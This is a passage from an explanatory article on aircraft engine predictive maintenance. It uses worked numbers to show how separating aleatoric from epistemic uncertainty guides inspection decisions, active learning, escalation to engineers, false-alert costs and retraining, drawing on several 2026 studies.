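Averaged over the whole distribution, the inspection is worth about 16 for engine A and 31 for engine B. If it costs 25, the planner should inspect only engine B. Inspecting engine B is worth more because it can change the forecast more and leaves less scatter, so the planner can safely wait in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for engine A.

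An inspection is worth nothing if no result could change the decision. If the hangar had only the slot at 20 flights, even a perfect inspection of engine B would waste money.

### Inspections that remove only part of the uncertainty

Real inspections leave some questions open. Because engines A and B have the same total variance and the same costs, the value of an inspection depends only on how much variance it removes:

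| Variance removed | Value of the inspection |
|---|---|
| 8 (half of engine A's epistemic part) | 9 |
| 16 (all of engine A's epistemic part) | 16 |
| 18 (half of engine B's epistemic part) | 18 |
| 27 (three quarters of engine B's epistemic part) | 25 |
| 36 (all of engine B's epistemic part) | 31 |
| 52.4 (the exact failure date) | 46 |

An inspection that removes half of the epistemic variance is not worth 25 for either engine. For engine B, it has to remove about three quarters to be worth that much. If the mechanics' estimate of the mean remaining life has an error variance of *e*, the inspection removes a fraction 36/(36 + *e*) of engine B's epistemic variance. This fraction is three quarters when *e* is 12, so their estimate needs a standard error of about 3.5 flights or less.

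The calculation also depends on how the network splits uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. If an ensemble gave engine B the same split as engine A, the planner would skip an inspection worth 31. Checking the calibration of the total forecast would not reveal the mistake.

### The 15% rule

Sharma's turbofan network estimates only aleatoric uncertainty, and Sharma recommends an inspection when the predicted standard deviation exceeds 15% of the predicted life. The rule requires an inspection for engine A, whose aleatoric standard deviation is 15.1% of its predicted 40 flights, but not for engine B, where the figure is 10.1%. If an inspection costs 25 and removes only epistemic uncertainty, following the rule loses 9 on engine A and forgoes a gain of 6 on engine B.

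The rule makes sense if the inspection measures something that the sensors miss. Two engines with identical readings may have cracks of different lengths in a turbine blade. The network's input doesn't include the cracks, so it learns the resulting difference in lifetimes as aleatoric variance, but a borescope can show them. An inspection that removed 27 of engine A's 36.4 units of aleatoric variance would be worth 25, so it would just pay for itself.

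If the scatter in predicted remaining life comes from future loads or random growth of damage, an inspection costs money and reveals nothing useful. An airline that is unsure where engine A will fly next month can learn more from its own flight schedule than from a camera inspection.

An engineer can tell which case applies by checking how strongly the wear measured in past inspections correlated with the forecast's error. The square of that correlation is roughly the share of the variance that an inspection would have removed. That share is three quarters at a correlation of about 0.87, but only a quarter at 0.5.

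The 15% threshold also ignores costs and hangar dates. An engine with 80 flights left and a standard deviation of 13 triggers an inspection, although its chance of failing within the next 30 flights is less than 1 in 10,000. An engine with 10 flights left and a standard deviation of 2 triggers one too, although it needs replacing whatever the mechanics find.

Sharma limits the logarithm of the network's predicted variance to at most 3, which could also affect the rule. If the labels are in flights, this caps the standard deviation at 4.5, and the rule could never trigger an inspection for an engine with more than 30 flights left. The average predicted spread on FD001 is 8.4 flights, which suggests that Sharma rescaled the labels. That would make the cap harmless, but anyone copying the rule should check the label scaling first.

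### Uncertainty about the replacement date

A planner can check whether more information might help by calculating the best replacement date separately for each network in an ensemble. If the hangar is always available, the five networks' best dates are 21, 25, 25, 30 and 33 flights for engine A, and 21, 27, 30, 33 and 39 for engine B. If all five dates fell before the same hangar slot, the disagreement between the networks would hardly matter.

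With data on only a few failures, the best maintenance date is uncertain even without a neural network. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that are repaired after each failure and may wear out faster after each repair. In a geometric process, each repair divides the average time to the next failure by a constant *a*. If *a* is 1.1 and the first failure comes after 100 days on average, the next two intervals average 91 and 83 days.

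For the simplest version, with a constant failure rate *λ* before the first failure, Wu and colleagues derived large-sample standard errors of about 3.5*a*/*n*<sup>1.5</sup> for *a* and 2*λ*/√*n* for *λ*, where *n* is the number of failures. With ten failures and an *a* of 1.1, the standard error of *a* is 0.12, so the planner can't tell whether the system is deteriorating. The standard error of *λ* is 63% of its value. With 30 failures, the standard error of *a* falls to 0.02.

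These formulas can be unreliable for small samples, so Wu and colleagues use simulation instead:

1. Multiplying the *i*-th interval by *λa*<sup>*i*−1</sup> gives a number from a standard exponential distribution, whatever the values of *a* and *λ*. The software can therefore simulate such numbers without knowing either value.
2. For each simulated set, the software works out how far the estimates would have been from the true values. Correcting the real estimates by these amounts gives one plausible pair of *a* and *λ*.
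3. The software calculates the quantity the planner needs for every plausible pair, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval.

They extend the method to gamma and Weibull lifetimes, where the risk of failure can rise with age and there is a best time for preventive replacement. They also test whether the records are good enough to tell the distributions apart, which the usual practice of choosing the best-fitting one does not show.

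Wu and colleagues applied the method to failures of aircraft air-conditioning systems. In the early cycles, replacement schedules with similar expected costs could have substantially different risks, so a single recommended date could mislead. A planner who sees two dates with nearly equal expected costs can choose the one with the lower risk of failure without gathering more information.

### Choosing which engines to learn from

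Good maintenance leaves few failures to learn from. In the example fleet, only about five engines in 100 fail before 167 flights, the cheapest age at which to replace them.

*Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026), which studies schedules that replace every machine at the same moment, warns that planners who learn only from the failures may replace machines too often. Its remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which calculates the share of engines surviving to each age as

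*S*(*t*) = Π (1 − *d*/*n*).

The product runs over every age up to *t* at which an engine failed, where *d* is the number that failed at that age and *n* is the number still running just before. If five of 100 engines fail one at a time before flight 167, the product is 99/100 × 98/99 × … × 95/96, or 95%. The replaced engines count in *n* for as long as they ran, which removes the bias. But if the airline replaces every engine by flight 167, the estimate stops there, and the engineer can use the records to estimate failures at 190 flights only by assuming a curve such as the Weibull.

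To learn more, the operator has to obtain records that normal maintenance would not produce. A factory can let a cheap pump run until it breaks, but no airline would fly an engine to failure on purpose. An airline can instead take apart an engine it has already removed and measure the wear. Boeing describes similar work on aircraft components, where inspections found higher readings associated with degradation, which led to early removals for detailed teardowns. A teardown measures damage but doesn't give a failure date, so an engineer still needs a degradation model to convert the measurement to a remaining life.

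Active learning means choosing which cases to label next. Total variance is a poor guide to this choice because it ranks engines A and B equally, and aleatoric variance favours engine A, although labelling it would reduce epistemic variance less. If the engineer obtains the actual lifetime of one engine with the same readings as A or B, Bayes' rule for normal distributions gives a new epistemic variance of *ea*/(*e* + *a*), where *e* is the old epistemic variance and *a* is the aleatoric variance. Epistemic variance falls from 16 to 11.1 for engine A and from 36 to 11.3 for engine B, so one lifetime from an engine like B removes about five times as much.

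The benefit also depends on how many future engines will resemble the chosen engine. If engine B has a rare defect that the manufacturer has since corrected, its record is of little use for the rest of the fleet.

Picking the ten engines with the highest epistemic variance together can produce ten examples of the same fault. It is better to choose a few, retrain the network and then choose again. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for estimating uncertainty, tests active learning in rounds like this. Its two data sets have about 20,000 and a million cases, so its results may not carry over to a fleet with five failures a year. Some of the budget should also go to engines chosen at random, because the network would learn most from engines with unfamiliar wear, and the epistemic estimate can be too low for them.

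### Handing cases to an engineer

A system can also pass uncertain cases to a person instead of acting on its own forecast. *probly* ranks cases by total uncertainty to decide which predictions to withhold, and uses the epistemic part to detect unfamiliar inputs. The same division suits maintenance. Either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty can be too high for a system to act on a forecast automatically, so the total is the right measure for flagging it. The separate parts then help the planner decide what to do next. Engine B needs an engineer, who may recognise the fault. Engine A mostly needs a safety margin, because an engineer with the same information as the network could not narrow its forecast much.

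*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) describes a system in which a recurrent network grades the wear of a cutting tool and a language model writes a report for the operator. After one tool's 18th cutting pass, the network graded the wear as early-stage with a confidence of only 0.55, and three of the five most influential signals pointed against that grade. The appropriate response was to inspect the tool before the next pass rather than replace it immediately. This is a single illustrative case, and the confidence figure combines both kinds of uncertainty, so the operator could not tell whether the tool was in an ambiguous state or unlike those in the training data.

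*Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026) tests networks that can abstain because of epistemic uncertainty. Even networks that performed well overall remained vulnerable to this uncertainty, and abstaining could reduce the risk of a bad decision. When a network abstains on one item, the factory usually pays only for a manual check. Checking an aircraft engine may also delay flights, and the planner should include that delay in the cost of inspection.

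A system that refers only uncertain forecasts to engineers will miss those that are confident but wrong, so engineers should also review a random sample of confident forecasts. If 2% of confident forecasts are badly wrong, reviewing 50 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one bad forecast, and reviewing 150 has a 95% chance.

### False alerts

In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that aircraft maintenance companies were changing their strategies to balance accuracy against risk. Even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false alerts when few engines are close to failure.

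On FD001, Sharma's network raised false alarms for only 4% of the engines that were not close to failure, and 89% of its alerts were right. But a quarter of the test engines were about to fail, which is far more than an airline would tolerate. In a fleet of 1,000 engines with ten close to failure, the same network would raise about ten correct alerts and 40 false ones, so four alerts in five would be false.

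Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alert triggers. With the costs from the engine example, and assuming that inspections always find the fault, 50 inspections at 25 each would cost 1,250 and prevent ten failures that would each have cost an extra 900. If every alert led directly to a replacement, and each wrongly flagged engine had 100 flights left worth 5 each, the 40 false alerts would waste 20,000 to save 9,000, so an alert this uncertain should lead to an inspection, not a removal.

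The calculation assumes that mechanics keep responding. If they find nothing wrong four times in five and start to ignore half the alerts, five failures go unprevented and cost 4,500. Boeing says it has reduced clutter in its monitoring service by adjusting the alert logic, changing how often alerts appear and tuning them to customers' preferences. Fewer alerts can also mean more missed faults, so an operator should count alerts and missed faults before and after such a change.

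Boeing claims in *Airplane Health Management* that this service is the only predictive maintenance product with regulators' approval to perform scheduled maintenance based on an aircraft's actual condition. The service includes thousands of preprogrammed alerts, and an engineer can check each one by asking which reading triggers it and why. A neural network that predicts lifetimes has no such list to check, so approval of the service is weak evidence that a regulator would accept such a network. Its developers would need other evidence, such as coverage on engines held back from training and tests on faults absent from the training data.

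### Retraining

The two kinds of uncertainty can also help an engineer decide when to retrain the model. If epistemic variance rises across the fleet, the engines' data probably no longer resemble the training data, and retraining on new records should help. If only aleatoric variance rises, a sensor may have become noisier, and the airline should repair it before collecting more data.

*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) found that in almost every scenario it tested, models deteriorated rapidly without regular retraining. A fixed retraining schedule was enough if it kept pace with changes in the data. The paper recommends retraining periodically, for example after every five batches of material.

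For engines, new labels arrive much more slowly. If 50 engines each fly once a day and the airline replaces them at 167 flights, it makes about 110 replacements a year but sees only about five failures. With monthly retraining, most months would add no new complete failure record. The airline can still use incomplete records and inspection results, but it makes more sense to retrain after a set number of new labels than after a set number of days.

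Retraining can also damage a model. If an engineer continues training a network on only the newest engine type, the weights change to suit that type and predictions for older engines may get worse, which researchers call forgetting. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied this problem with maintenance data from Bosch covering 25 product configurations over five years. Bosch's machines generate too much data to store it all and retrain from scratch each time, so the study tested continual learning, which updates a model with new data while trying to preserve what it learned earlier, and combined it with robust optimisation. Continual learning predicted better than the baselines, which included continued training on new data alone, online learning and a separate model for each configuration. Its cost-related indicators were also more than 40% lower.

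This is stronger evidence for updating models carefully than most simulated studies provide, because the data come from a working manufacturer. The study compares ways of updating a model, so it is not evidence for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The saving may be smaller for an airline with few failures. Records from a few dozen engines are small enough to keep, so the airline can retrain on all of them and avoid most forgetting. It should still hold back some engines of each older type for testing, because a test on only the newest engines would miss worse forecasts for the others.
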